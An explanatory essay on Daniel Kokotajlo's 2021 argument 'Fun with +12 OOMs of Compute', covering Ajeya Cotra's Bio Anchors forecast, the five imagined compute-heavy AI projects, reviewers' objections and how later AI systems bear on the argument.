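# Daniel Kokotajlo's "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute" and how its argument aged

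## The Bio Anchors forecast and Kokotajlo's objection to it

*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* is an essay on AI forecasting that the philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 March 2021. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, commissioned it as part of a larger investigation of AI timelines, or how soon AI will change the world on a large scale. Kokotajlo was responding to *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a forecast known as Bio Anchors that Ajeya Cotra wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It is over 200 pages long with the appendices, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, calls it "the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s". Cotra's central estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was near 2050. Kokotajlo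 thought it should be nearer 2040, and he attributed the difference to one quantity, the amount of computation needed to train such a system.

Both of them measure computation, or compute, in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating point operation, roughly one addition or one multiplication. Developers train a neural network by feeding it example after example and adjusting its parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) a little each time. The FLOP figure for a training run is the total number of operations this takes. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3×10^23 FLOP, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, took about 10^23. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so "+12 OOMs" means a trillion times more. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* rounds both systems to 10^23, and a trillion times that is 10^35. Starting from GPT-3's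 unrounded figure would give 3×10^35, but the estimates in this dispute are uncertain by many orders of magnitude, so a factor of three doesn't affect the arguments.

Transformative AI, or TAI, is AI that brings about a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra quantified this as the economy growing about ten times faster, at roughly 30% a year instead of 3%. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described her forecast as one about a single trained model whose copies cause the transition. Her report sketches two models that might do this. One could take over a wide range of human jobs more or less at once. The other, an automated scientist or engineer, could speed up research so much that some further technology completes the transition within a couple of years.

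### The four inputs

Cotra's method treats the question of when TAI will arrive as a question about compute. The first input to the forecast is the training requirement distribution. It covers the minimum compute needed to train TAI if researchers had only the ideas of 2020 and a few years to work out the engineering. Nobody knows that amount, so she spread probability over an enormous range. The second input is algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that lets people reach the same result with less compute. The third and fourth are the price of compute and the willingness to spend, meaning how many dollars somebody would put into one training run.

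For the last three she made fairly simple assumptions. Algorithmic progress would halve the training requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the biological comparison used, until the total reduction reached a limit of between two and five orders of magnitude. A dollar would buy about 4×10^17 FLOP in 2025, and the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that sum would double every two years or so until it reached 1% of the output of the richest economy. Multiplying a given year's budget by that year's FLOP per dollar gives the largest affordable training run. The chance that TAI is affordable by that year is the share of the training requirement distribution that falls at or below that amount, after lowering the requirement to account for algorithmic progress since 2020.

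According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra spent most of her time on the training requirement and relatively little on the other three inputs. It objects that she gave only a single best guess for each of those three, with no spread. If those inputs are fixed curves, almost all the uncertainty about the date comes from the training requirement distribution, so anyone who disagrees with that distribution will also disagree with the forecast.

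### The six anchors

To build the distribution, Cotra looked in biology for quantities that might resemble the cost of producing an intelligent system. She called them anchors. Three of the six begin with a working human brain, which on her central estimate performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP each second. She allowed a transformative model ten times as much, on the view that the architectures of 2020 were somewhat less refined than the brain's. From the usual ratio of computation to size in existing networks she then inferred about 3×10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training cost follows from a formula:

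training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

Here F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second (a second of experience at human speed) and P is its number of parameters. The bracket gives the number of trials the model must learn from. K and α come from measurements on existing systems, and α is about 0.8. H is the horizon length, which is how long the model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. For predicting the next word of a text, the horizon is about a second. If a model spends two subjective years writing a novel and gets a reader's feedback only at the end, the horizon is two years. Each trial lasts H subjective seconds, so a horizon a thousand times as long makes training take a thousand times as much compute.

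Cotra named horizon length as her biggest source of uncertainty, so she split this family of estimates into three anchors. The short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium horizon from there to about twelve days, and the long horizon from about nine hours to 32 years. She argued for long horizons by analogy with evolution. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does, and natural selection tuned that ability in our ancestors over generations that lasted months or years. It might take a similar amount of experience to tell which of two models learns better. She also listed several ways developers might avoid the problem. For example, human overseers can reward a good step long before its consequences arrive, and some skills that a model learns on short tasks may carry over to longer ones.

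The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but shrinks the model's parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 7.5×10^8. The idea is that evolution selected among compact genomes that build large brains, and that engineers might manage something similar. The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32, which is 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra thought this was far too low. AlphaStar had needed the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes of experience to learn one game, so she raised the median by three orders of magnitude. For the evolution anchor, she estimated that all the animal nervous systems alive at a typical moment perform about 10^25 FLOP per second, and multiplied that by the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons to get 10^41 FLOP.

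Cotra then lowered the probability that TAI would need relatively little compute. She reasoned that if AlphaStar's training compute or a little more were enough, some company would have trained TAI already, or would at least be earning a great deal from something close to it. So she set the probability below 10^23 FLOP to zero, reduced it between 10^23 and 10^27, and scaled up the remaining probabilities proportionally until they summed to 100%. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability to these cuts, and its median rose to 10^28. Cotra treated this loss as a reason to give the anchor less weight.

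| Anchor | What the training run resembles | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain learning from birth to age 32 | ~10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network on the scale of the brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | ~10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, with feedback after years | ~3×10^33 | 10% |
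| Medium horizon | A network on the scale of the brain, with feedback after hours or days | ~3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A network on the scale of the brain, with feedback after months or years | ~10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | ~10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Something costlier than evolution | above the rest | 10% |

Cotra wrote that the weights depend on intuitions that may differ from person to person. She treated the long horizon as a "naive default" that errs on the cautious side, and gave an 80% chance that it, or something requiring less compute, would work. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected shortcuts to shorten the horizon by two or three orders of magnitude, but not by five or six.

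The overall median follows almost directly from the table. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together account for 35% of the probability. Half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30% lies below its median of 3×10^34, which adds 15% and brings the total to 50%. This count is rough because each anchor is a wide distribution. Some of the probability from the first three anchors lies above 3×10^34, and some from the long-horizon and evolution anchors lies below it. These roughly cancel, so the median of the whole mixture is near 10^35.

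American output was about $21 trillion in 2020, and at 3% growth a year, 1% of it would be about $500 billion in 2050. The price of compute would have halved ten times between 2025 and 2050, so a dollar would buy about 4×10^20 FLOP and the largest affordable training run would be about 2×10^32 FLOP. On the medium-horizon anchor, thirty years of algorithmic progress would make that compute about a thousand times as effective, so the run would be equivalent to about 2×10^35 FLOP using 2020 methods. Forecasters call this figure effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a chosen year. The affordable amount therefore passes the median requirement around mid-century. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the model's actual results as a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own overall median was 2050,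 according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a write-up from a forecasting tournament.

### A trillion times more compute in 2016

Kokotajlo accepted this framework but disputed Cotra's estimate of how much compute a transformative model would need. He started from a fixed amount, 10^35 FLOP, and asked what people could build with it.

Kokotajlo imagines that a "Compute Fairy" visits the Earth in 2016 and makes all computers, including students' laptops, twelve orders of magnitude faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers then carry on for five years as they did in reality, but on a far larger scale. DeepMind uses 10^35 FLOP on its successor to AlphaStar, and OpenAI uses as much on its version of GPT-3. Academic projects that took 10^20 FLOP in our world get 10^32. Kokotajlo sketches five systems that people might build in such a world, from a vast game-playing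 agent to a simulated evolution, and then asks what he calls Question Two: how likely is it that TAI appears by the end of 2020?

Question Two maps closely onto Bio Anchors. It amounts to asking how likely it is that 10^35 FLOP or less would be enough to train a transformative model with 2020's ideas, and the answer is the share of the training requirement distribution that lies below 10^35. The five years also fit, since Cotra had allowed her imaginary researchers two to five years of effort. Kokotajlo asked readers to set aside clever objections about the fairy, for instance that her visit might persuade people that they live in a simulation, or frighten them into taking more care over safety.

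Cotra's median was about 10^35, so her implied answer was 50%. Kokotajlo answered 90%. He wrote that his own reasoning alone would put the figure at 99%, because he could hardly think of a plausible way for all five projects to fail. He took off nine points for other people's views and for obstacles he had not thought of. These estimates were intuitive, and he described the thought experiment as an intuition pump and his post as more subjective and "hand-wavy" than a list of technical corrections would have been. The thought experiment does not prove that a reader who imagines the same world and feels unsure is mistaken. But Cotra's weights also rested on judgment, and the thought experiment gives people a second way to consult their own judgment, without relying on comparisons with brains, genomes or nematode worms.

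### What a different answer does to the date

Kokotajlo found that if a reader answers 80% and leaves the rest of Cotra's model unchanged, the median date becomes "2040-ish rather than 2050-ish".

Raising the probability below 10^35 FLOP from 50% to 80% multiplies it by 1.6. If the lower half of the distribution keeps its shape, each part of it grows by the same factor, and the upper half shrinks to the remaining 20%. On Cotra's assumptions, the largest training run of 2040 would be worth at most about 5×10^33 FLOP in 2020 terms, so all the probability her model gives to TAI by that date comes from the lower half and grows by a factor of 1.6. A date to which she gave 30% now gets 48%. Her model gives 10% for 2031 and 50% for 2052, and a straight line between those points puts the 30% mark at about 2041.

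Ten years is a cautious figure, partly because 80% is well below Kokotajlo's own answer, but mainly because the calculation scales up the lower half of the distribution without changing its shape. Someone who imagines the world of the Compute Fairy and finds 10^35 FLOP ample will probably also think 10^31 or 10^32 more promising than Cotra did, and every shift of that kind brings the date forward again. Without such shifts, even a reader who is certain that 10^35 would be enough only doubles the lower half. Cotra's 25% mark then becomes the new median, which falls in about 2039 on the same straight line. To get a median in the 2020s or early 2030s from the model, one has to think much smaller amounts of compute are more likely to be enough than Cotra did, or else change one of the other three inputs.

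Kokotajlo also disagreed with other parts of the report. Replying to a review of the essay, he recalled that he had read Bio Anchors many times, annotated it, and begun several documents listing his disagreements. He found that some of them barely changed the final date, while a few changed it a lot. The training requirement changed it most, so he wrote about that and dropped the others, which he dismisses in the essay as "minor nitpicks". He mostly deferred to Cotra on the price of compute. She assumed it would halve every two and a half years, slower than the historical average of about a year and a half, but he thought the difference justifiable because Moore's law, the long and regular improvement of computer chips, seemed to be slowing. He was less sure about her spending forecast, and thought that trillion-dollar spending might come by 2030, whereas she expected the increase to take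 decades. The forecast's treatment of algorithmic progress, which later turned out to be a serious weakness, plays no part in his argument.

Kokotajlo also had a practical reason for the choice. He believed that most arguments about timelines come down to whether people can get TAI "just by throwing more compute at the problem", and that the participants usually don't say how much compute they mean. With unlimited compute the answer is trivially yes, because a blind search through possible designs would eventually find one. Fixing the amount at 10^35 FLOP gives the two sides something definite to disagree about. Cotra had also published an interactive version of her model, so anyone could enter a different distribution and see the new date. Kokotajlo attached a poll to the essay and asked readers whose answer was below 90% to explain what would stop all five of his imagined projects from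 working.

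## Would a trillion times more compute have been enough?

Kokotajlo based his answer of 90% on five imagined projects. Each is something people had built or sketched by 2020, scaled up to use roughly 10^35 FLOP. He warned that he was not an AI scientist and would get some things wrong in both directions. He asked readers to picture the best version of each design, built by experts who had practised on smaller ones.

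### Five ways to spend 10^35 FLOP

OmegaStar is an enlarged AlphaStar. AlphaStar had about 10^8 parameters, a tenth as many as a honeybee has synapses. OmegaStar would have ten million times more, roughly the size of a human brain. If the amount of practice stays the same, training compute grows in proportion to network size, so learning StarCraft would take 10^23 × 10^7 = 10^30 FLOP. Kokotajlo treated this as an upper limit, because larger networks seemed to need less practice to reach a given level. The online shop Steam sold about 30,000 games, and giving OmegaStar the same amount of practice at each would take 3×10^34 FLOP, rounded down in the essay to 10^34, a tenth of the budget. OmegaStar would also learn to predict text, images and video, and would chat with billions of people. Kokotajlo hoped that such a large network would learn general skills that carry over from one game to the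 next.

Amp(GPT-7) begins with a successor to GPT-3 that has 10^17 parameters and is trained on 10^17 tokens (words, pieces of words, or their equivalents in sound and video). Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so this step uses 6×10^34 FLOP. People would then write a library of functions that call the model to search the web, click on a page, check a fact or split a task into parts. Kokotajlo uses the term "bureaucracy" for a large network of such calls. The most elaborate bureaucracies would run continually, save notes for later use and keep a text file of their goals. Finally, he adds artificial evolution. Fifty thousand bureaucracies each run for 100 million calls, which is about three years at one call per second. The best ones reproduce, and the process repeats for 50,000 generations.

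That makes 2.5×10^17 calls, which at six FLOP per parameter take 1.5×10^35 FLOP. A commenter pointed out that running a trained model takes only two FLOP per parameter per token, since the other four are used only in training, which lowers the total to 5×10^34. The same commenter noticed a larger error in the other direction, which is that the calculation counts only one token per call. If a typical call uses a thousand tokens, the evolution needs a thousand times as much compute. To get back within the compute budget, Kokotajlo would have to cut both the population and the number of generations from 50,000 to about 1,600.

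Crystal Nights, named after a short story by Greg Egan, would rerun evolution. Programmers would build a virtual planet, stock it with primitive creatures that have virtual genomes, and let it run for up to a billion simulated years. Cotra estimated that evolution took 10^41 FLOP, so the project would have to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo thought this might be feasible because "evolution is pretty dumb". An earlier estimate by Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman ranged from 10^38 to 10^51 FLOP, which puts the shortfall between a factor of 1,000 and a factor of 10^16. Cotra's figure also covers only the animals' nervous systems, so simulating the planet's physics would take additional compute.

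Skunkworks applies the compute to engineering. Kokotajlo modeled it on antennas that an evolutionary search program designed for a NASA spacecraft. A pair of them reached 93% efficiency, against 38% for a contractor's conventional pair, and took three person-months instead of five. Skunkworks would make each simulation a million times more detailed and try 1,000 variations of a design over 1,000 generations, which together would take a trillion times more compute. Kokotajlo was unsure whether this would be transformative, though he thought it might help people design nanomachines or weapons of mass destruction. A commenter from the aerospace industry replied that a lack of good experimental data was often what limited work in that field. For example, engineers know little about how propellant sloshes in zero gravity, and a more detailed simulation doesn't supply the missing measurements.

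Neuromorph is an approximate simulation of a human brain. A standard detailed model of a neuron takes 1.2 million FLOP per simulated second, so a whole brain takes about 10^17 FLOP per simulated second, or about 10^25 per simulated year. Researchers would scan somebody's brain as well as they could, fill in what the scan missed with random but biologically plausible details, and see whether the simulation learned anything in a year. The compute would be enough for 10^10 such years, so they could run 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains, adjusting the details after each generation.

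### Inputs without outcomes

One LessWrong reviewer praised Kokotajlo for fixing an amount of compute and asking what people could build with it, but found the five examples much less convincing because they "describe inputs, not outcomes". In the Skunkworks example, for instance, Kokotajlo establishes that engineers would run bigger simulations and more searches, but leaves readers to infer that something world-changing would result. On this view, one sentence about scaling up language models, game-playing, artificial life, engineering and brain simulation could have replaced all five examples.

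To show that the numbers in Amp were chosen without a sense of scale, the reviewer worked out a version for GPT-3, with 1,600 bureaucracies over 1,600 generations and 10,000 calls each. At the essay's own rate, this would take about 3×10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-3, yet nobody had tried it. If 1,600 generations are too few, the reviewer asked, what are they too few to achieve, and what would 50,000 achieve?

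Kokotajlo conceded much of this. He had run short of time and space, and had hoped that readers would object to particular designs so that he could argue for them in the comments. He would have started with scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors shrink predictably as its size, data and compute grow, and extrapolated them to GPT-7. He would have added that abilities such as learning a task from a few examples had appeared as models grew, and that more would probably follow. He would also have argued that enlarging a system that is superhuman at StarCraft makes it superhuman at all games. (AlphaStar actually ranked above 99.8% of human players, which is short of the very best.) He later admitted that he had never spelled these arguments out to his own satisfaction and might be overrating them.

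He also held back because he already found it "a bit iffy" to sketch designs for general AI on the internet, and making a forceful case that they would succeed seemed worse. He chose twelve orders of magnitude partly to keep some distance between his sketches and anything a company could build soon. The precaution is understandable, but readers can't weigh an argument he withheld. The essay persuades people who already expect scaling to continue, but gives others little reason to expect it.

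Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret were friendlier readers but had a similar difficulty. In their *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”*, an attempt at something close to peer review, they found all five scenarios worrying and broadly agreed with moving probability towards smaller amounts of compute. However, they asked why Kokotajlo had stopped at GPT-7 and not GPT-8 or GPT-9. A trend can only be extended for tasks on which GPT-3 had already made progress, and the essay doesn't explain whether running a bureaucracy is one of them. They also asked how much OmegaStar would depend on people, since AlphaStar had learned partly from records of human games.

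### A worm for three dollars

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned Neuromorph by considering a much smaller brain, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Using the essay's estimate of compute per neuron, simulating a day in the life of 100 worms over 100 generations would take 3×10^17 FLOP, which would cost about $3. Shah asked why nobody had done it for worms if Neuromorph had a good chance of working on people.

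Kokotajlo replied that Neuromorph was the weakest of the five, though he still gave it better than even odds. He also argued that worms are harder to simulate per neuron than human brains. Every worm has the same 302 neurons in the same places, so its genes could specify each one separately, whereas the human genome is far too small to do that for a brain and must rely on general rules. He added that worm researchers wanted to copy the animal faithfully, while he only wanted something that worked. Shah answered that a hundredfold increase in difficulty would raise the price to $300.

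Shah's deeper worry was that a project like this leaves many details unspecified. If the researchers guess at them, they get gibberish, and if they search over every possibility, they use up the compute. Shah didn't claim to know which detail would cause trouble, and thought people only find out by trying. Kokotajlo countered that neural networks tend to work even when their designers get things wrong, so a large search should at least find something as good as an ordinary network of the same size. Both admitted that they hadn't read the literature on worms, and Kokotajlo lowered his estimate somewhat. Shah felt much the same about the other four designs, because people don't usually build better artefacts than evolution does, and under Cotra's estimates, reproducing a brain's abilities could easily take more than 10^35 FLOP.

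Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written a report on the dangers of power-seeking AI, discussed the argument at length with Kokotajlo. He ended up at 65% on Question Two, and at 35% on a narrower version in which models trained with short horizons are enough. He expected the trends in language models to continue for a while, but thought that better scores on text prediction and multiple-choice tests might not add up to a system that plans and acts in the world. He cited DeepMind's language model Gopher, which in 2021 had gained relatively little from scale in mathematics and logical reasoning.

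Carlsmith also worried that people in earlier decades could have imagined a trillion times more compute and drawn the same conclusion. Kokotajlo agreed that Neuromorph and Skunkworks do badly on this test. But he thought that OmegaStar and Amp pass it, because before about 2015 nobody had evidence that larger networks kept improving. He wrote that leading experts in 2010 would have doubted that Amp could produce grammatical English. For Crystal Nights, he suggested instead that if breeders could turn chimpanzees into a species as intelligent as ours using fewer than a trillion animals, the project should succeed from a similar starting point. Carlsmith replied that getting to the chimpanzee was a huge amount of the work.

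Nearly everyone who answered the poll under the essay agreed with Kokotajlo, which surprised him because he had expected many answers of 10%, 20% or 50%. The respondents were readers of a forum where short timelines were popular, and they had just read his case for 90%. When he spoke to people individually, he found several who answered below 80%.

### From 90% to 80%

Those conversations led Kokotajlo to publish a list of ways in which 10^35 FLOP might fall short. The scaling laws might break, as they arguably had for an older type of network. He put the chance that this and related problems would make the designs based on enlarged networks fail at 15%, and the chance that the remaining designs would then all fail too at 30%, which together give about a 5% chance that every design fails. He gave a 10% chance that long horizons would prove unavoidable for anything transformative, even for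 Amp and simulated evolution, and reserved another 5% for things he hadn't thought of. That left an 80% chance that 10^35 FLOP would be enough. He considered correcting for bias and deferring to academics and financial markets, but did little of either. He became more confident that he was basically right, because he had heard the counterarguments and thought them weak.

The calculation treats the failure of the enlarged networks and the failure of the other projects as independent. Shah's objection suggests that they aren't, because a hidden difficulty that makes OmegaStar fail might well make Neuromorph fail too. Suppose the other projects would fail 80% of the time, instead of 30%, in worlds where the enlarged networks fail. The final answer drops only to about 74%. But Kokotajlo also wrote that he could fairly easily be persuaded to raise the 15% to 40%. With both changes, the answer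 is about 56%, not far from Cotra's 50%. So his 80% depends heavily on his confidence in enlarged networks, and the variety of the five designs supports it less than it seems to.

The list mentions running out of data only in passing, among the unknowns. Kokotajlo preferred to treat it as something that might delay TAI by a couple of years without changing the answer to Question Two. Later research on scaling laws makes it look more serious, at least for Amp. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text, and that parameters and data should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same training compute because it had learned from more than four times as much text.

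The 2022 rule meant that the same compute could train a better model, but it also required more data. With the compute of GPT-7, it calls for about 2×10^16 parameters and 4.5×10^17 tokens. Kokotajlo's scenario provides no extra text, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of usable public text written by people is around 3×10^14 tokens, about 1/1,500 of what the rule requires. By the same rule, all of that text would justify a training run of only about 3×10^28 FLOP.

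Video and audio would close part of the gap, and the other designs largely avoid it. OmegaStar gets its experience by playing, and Crystal Nights and Neuromorph generate theirs by simulation. Developers of language models have since moved toward generating training data too. They train models on text written by other models, and since 2024 they have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. In this kind of training, more compute produces more data. That supports Kokotajlo's view that a shortage of text need not stop progress, although developers had to work out the methods for language models after 2020.

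### The designs and their successors

Amp has aged best. Language-model agents now search the web, write and run code, keep notes in files and hand parts of a task to other agents, much as Kokotajlo described. Blanco (2026) reports in *Station* that Stephen Chung's team released a system in August 2026 in which agents from several model families pursue a shared research goal without a coordinator, and that it produced new results on five open mathematical problems. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, used teams of agents to improve quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy and chemistry. Carlsmith's example of mathematics, where scale had seemed to help little, therefore now counts against the sceptics. These agents needed far less than 10^35 FLOP, which is evidence that organising calls to a model into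 a larger agent was a sound idea. However, they depend a good deal on later training methods, so they don't establish what an enormous GPT-3 would have done with the methods of 2020.

The evolutionary half of Amp has a successor too. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced an agent that evolves computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the agent keeps a population of programs, a language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. The model isn't trained on the problem. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that the whole search happens while running an already trained model, as it would in Amp. So the GPT-3-sized experiment that nobody had bothered to run became worthwhile once the models were better.

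*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs, each 100 steps long, of four such systems. The best program at the end of a run was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one, and most steps went into branches that led nowhere. The most common edit was adjusting a number, and about 30% of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. These runs are tiny compared with Amp's 50,000 generations, but they give some reason to doubt that a search keeps improving its results just because there is enough compute to continue it.

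Scoring the results is a further difficulty. On programming contests, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the winning programs on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning that their programs had improved on the public tests but not on the hidden ones. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Amp would have to compare 50,000 bureaucracies that had each worked for three subjective years on open-ended tasks, and Kokotajlo doesn't specify how anyone would score them. More compute doesn't obviously help with that. Skunkworks also depends on a reliable score, and evolved programs have so far done best where a computer can check the answer.

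Existing systems resemble OmegaStar less closely. DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, was a single network with about a billion parameters that could play Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm. It learned mostly by imitating other programs that had already mastered each task. DeepMind's SIMA agents follow spoken or written instructions in commercial video games, and the second version, from 2025, is built around the language model Gemini. Developers reached general game-playing by starting from language and adding games, the reverse of Kokotajlo's order. Neither system tests whether a brain-sized network that practised 30,000 games would develop general skills by itself. AlphaEvolve doesn't test Crystal Nights either, because it starts from a model trained on a large share of what people have written, whereas Crystal Nights starts from primitive creatures and has to evolve intelligence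 without that help.

Small-scale experiments have given Neuromorph some support. In 2024 a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published a simulated worm that wriggles towards food, with 136 of its 302 neurons fitted to measured data. The same year, researchers simulated an entire fruit fly brain of more than 125,000 neurons from a map of its wiring, and correctly predicted which cells trigger feeding. Another group built a network from the measured wiring of the fly's visual system and set the unknown properties of its cells by training it to detect motion. The activity of the simulated cells matched recordings from real ones. That is close to what Kokotajlo proposed, and it counts against Shah's expectation of gibberish. But the group had a map of nearly every connection and trained the network on one narrow task. Nobody has such a map of a human brain, so Neuromorph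 would have to search for much of the wiring as well. Kokotajlo thought that search would be manageable because the genome has little room for complicated instructions, but the fly experiments don't test that argument.

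## What the argument implied for smaller increases in compute, and what has happened since GPT-3

When *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* appeared, nobody expected to have 10^35 FLOP within a few years, so a reader could agree with Kokotajlo that this much would be enough for TAI and still see no reason to expect TAI soon. This was the main complaint in Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret's March 2021 review. They thought the essay's relevance depended on a premise Kokotajlo never defended, that compute could increase a trillionfold quickly. They had only looked quickly at Cotra's report, but most of the hardware progress they found there relied on technologies that didn't yet work or didn't yet scale. That seemed odd support for an essay about what is possible without new ideas. The essay's Compute Fairy also supplies extra bandwidth, which in reality grows far more slowly than compute.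 The reviewers added that if the most convincing routes to TAI need resources nobody will have for a long time, some people might come away expecting TAI later than before.

Kokotajlo replied that he didn't expect anything like +12 OOMs soon, and thought people could add about six at most in the short term. He based his argument on the probability distribution over training requirements. If +12 OOMs would very likely be enough, then +6 is more likely to be enough than it would be if even +12 were doubtful. He granted that this holds only if other things are equal. A reader could put all the extra probability between +9 and +12, and their near-term forecast wouldn't change. For a reader who thinks +12 OOMs would be enough with 80% probability, he put the median date in the late 2030s, assuming the lower half of Cotra's distribution keeps its shape.

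### Bridges and coins

One of the reviewers then admitted to misreading Kokotajlo, who had put most of the probability *by* the 10^35 mark, not *at* it. But the reviewer still saw no argument about +6 OOMs. The reviewer argued that showing how to make something for a trillion dollars shouldn't make anyone more confident that it can be made for a million. If the method works for a million, the inventor should describe the million-dollar version.

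Kokotajlo answered with an analogy. Someone overhears that a town is building a bridge and wonders how much steel it will take. Knowing little about bridges, this person considers anything from 10^2 to 10^9 tons possible, then learns that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. The local one will almost certainly need less than about 10^5. Kokotajlo would renormalise, removing the probability above 10^5 and scaling up the rest in proportion, as Cotra did after ruling out very small training runs. He saw no reason to concentrate the removed probability just below 10^5 instead. If each of the seven factors of ten started with a one in seven chance, each of the three that remain now has a one in three chance, so learning about the longest bridge has more than doubled the chance that the local one needs only a few hundred tons.

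He accepted that real evidence is messier than this. His choice to write about 12 OOMs instead of 6 suggests that he may have been unable to make the case for 6. His calculations for Crystal Nights, the simulated evolution, also suggest that a version with only 6 OOMs would fail. But he wrote elsewhere that he could have made much the same point with +6, though not with +3.

Another commenter objected to the renormalising itself, using a game with two fair coins. The player scores 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the player scores 2 when the second coin lands heads and 3 when it lands tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 50%, 25% and 25%. Learning that the second coin landed heads rules out a score of 3, and renormalising then gives 67% for a score of 1 and 33% for a score of 2. But the two coins are independent, so the right answer is 50% each.

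Kokotajlo pointed out that deleting and rescaling still works here, provided one applies it to the four combinations of coins instead of the three scores. Seeing heads removes the only way to score 3, and also removes one of the two ways to score 1. Bayes' rule expresses the same thing:

new probability of k ∝ old probability of k × probability of the evidence if k is true

In the game, the last factor is 1/2 for a score of 1, 1 for a score of 2 and 0 for a score of 3. Multiplying gives 25, 25 and 0, which is why the split is even. Scaling up every surviving possibility by the same amount is correct only when the evidence is equally probable under all of them. For the essay, k is the number of extra OOMs that TAI needs, so scaling evenly is correct only if a convincing argument that 12 OOMs suffice is as likely in a world that needs 4 as in a world that needs 10.

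The commenter thought not. Perhaps 80% of their credence in a very small compute requirement came from the chance that some combination of methods would have a dramatic, unforeseen effect. The other 20% came from straightforward scaling, which is what Kokotajlo's projects are all about. For a reader who moves from Cotra's 50% to 80% on Question Two, plain renormalising multiplies every probability in the lower half by 1.6, so a 10% chance that very little compute is enough becomes 16%. If only a fifth of that 10% is scaled up, it becomes about 11%. The commenter offered the 80% and 20% off the cuff, and was sure only that the right answer lay somewhere between full renormalising and no change.

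Kokotajlo conceded that people know something about how such evidence bears on the alternatives, but he thought its uneven effect on them favoured his argument. He argued that methods that scale don't start scaling only at +7 OOMs. The case that 12 OOMs are enough is almost as strong for 11, and only slightly weaker again for 10, so it also counts against many of the worlds that need 10 to 12. He therefore thought the low end should gain even more probability than it would from simple renormalising. The commenter agreed that this follows for readers who find 9 OOMs ample for the same reasons as 12.

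The coin game does show that renormalising needs justification, but how much this weakens Kokotajlo's argument depends on the date in question. On Cotra's assumptions, the largest training run of 2040 is equivalent to more than +10 OOMs, so extra probability between +7 and +10 is enough to make her median earlier. The chance of TAI by 2030 depends almost entirely on the low end of the compute range, where the essay offers little evidence that a sceptic would have to accept.

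### The cliff at +12

Kokotajlo had another argument that doesn't depend on how people arrive at their probabilities. He drew a distribution for an imaginary reader who answers 80% to Question Two and "really really" doesn't want to believe in short timelines. This reader gives a 1% chance that TAI needs one more OOM, 2% that it needs two, and so on, reaching about 20% by +6. That leaves 60% for the range from +7 to +12, an average of ten points per OOM. The last 20% covers everything beyond +12, including 2% for the possibility that not even repeating evolution would work. Such a reader considers +11 far more likely than +13. Kokotajlo thought no one could justify so steep a drop, given how little anyone knows about how much compute TAI needs.

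Kokotajlo's rule of thumb was that someone who puts 80% of their probability by +12 orders of magnitude of compute should put at least 50% by +9 and at least 25% by +6. He gave the smaller increases more than that minimum, with about 40% between +1 and +6 and about 40% between +7 and +12.

The reviewer defended the drop by arguing that if a trillion times more compute doesn't produce TAI, current methods must be badly inadequate in some way, and another factor of ten is unlikely to fix that. This is a fair reason to put little probability just above +12, but it doesn't explain why so much should be just below. Cotra's anchors are a better reason for that. The short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors have medians at roughly +8, +10.5 and +11.5, and she gives the three a combined weight of 60%. A reader who trusts those comparisons has grounds for a hump in that range, although each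 anchor is spread so widely that the hump should be lower and smoother than the one Kokotajlo drew.

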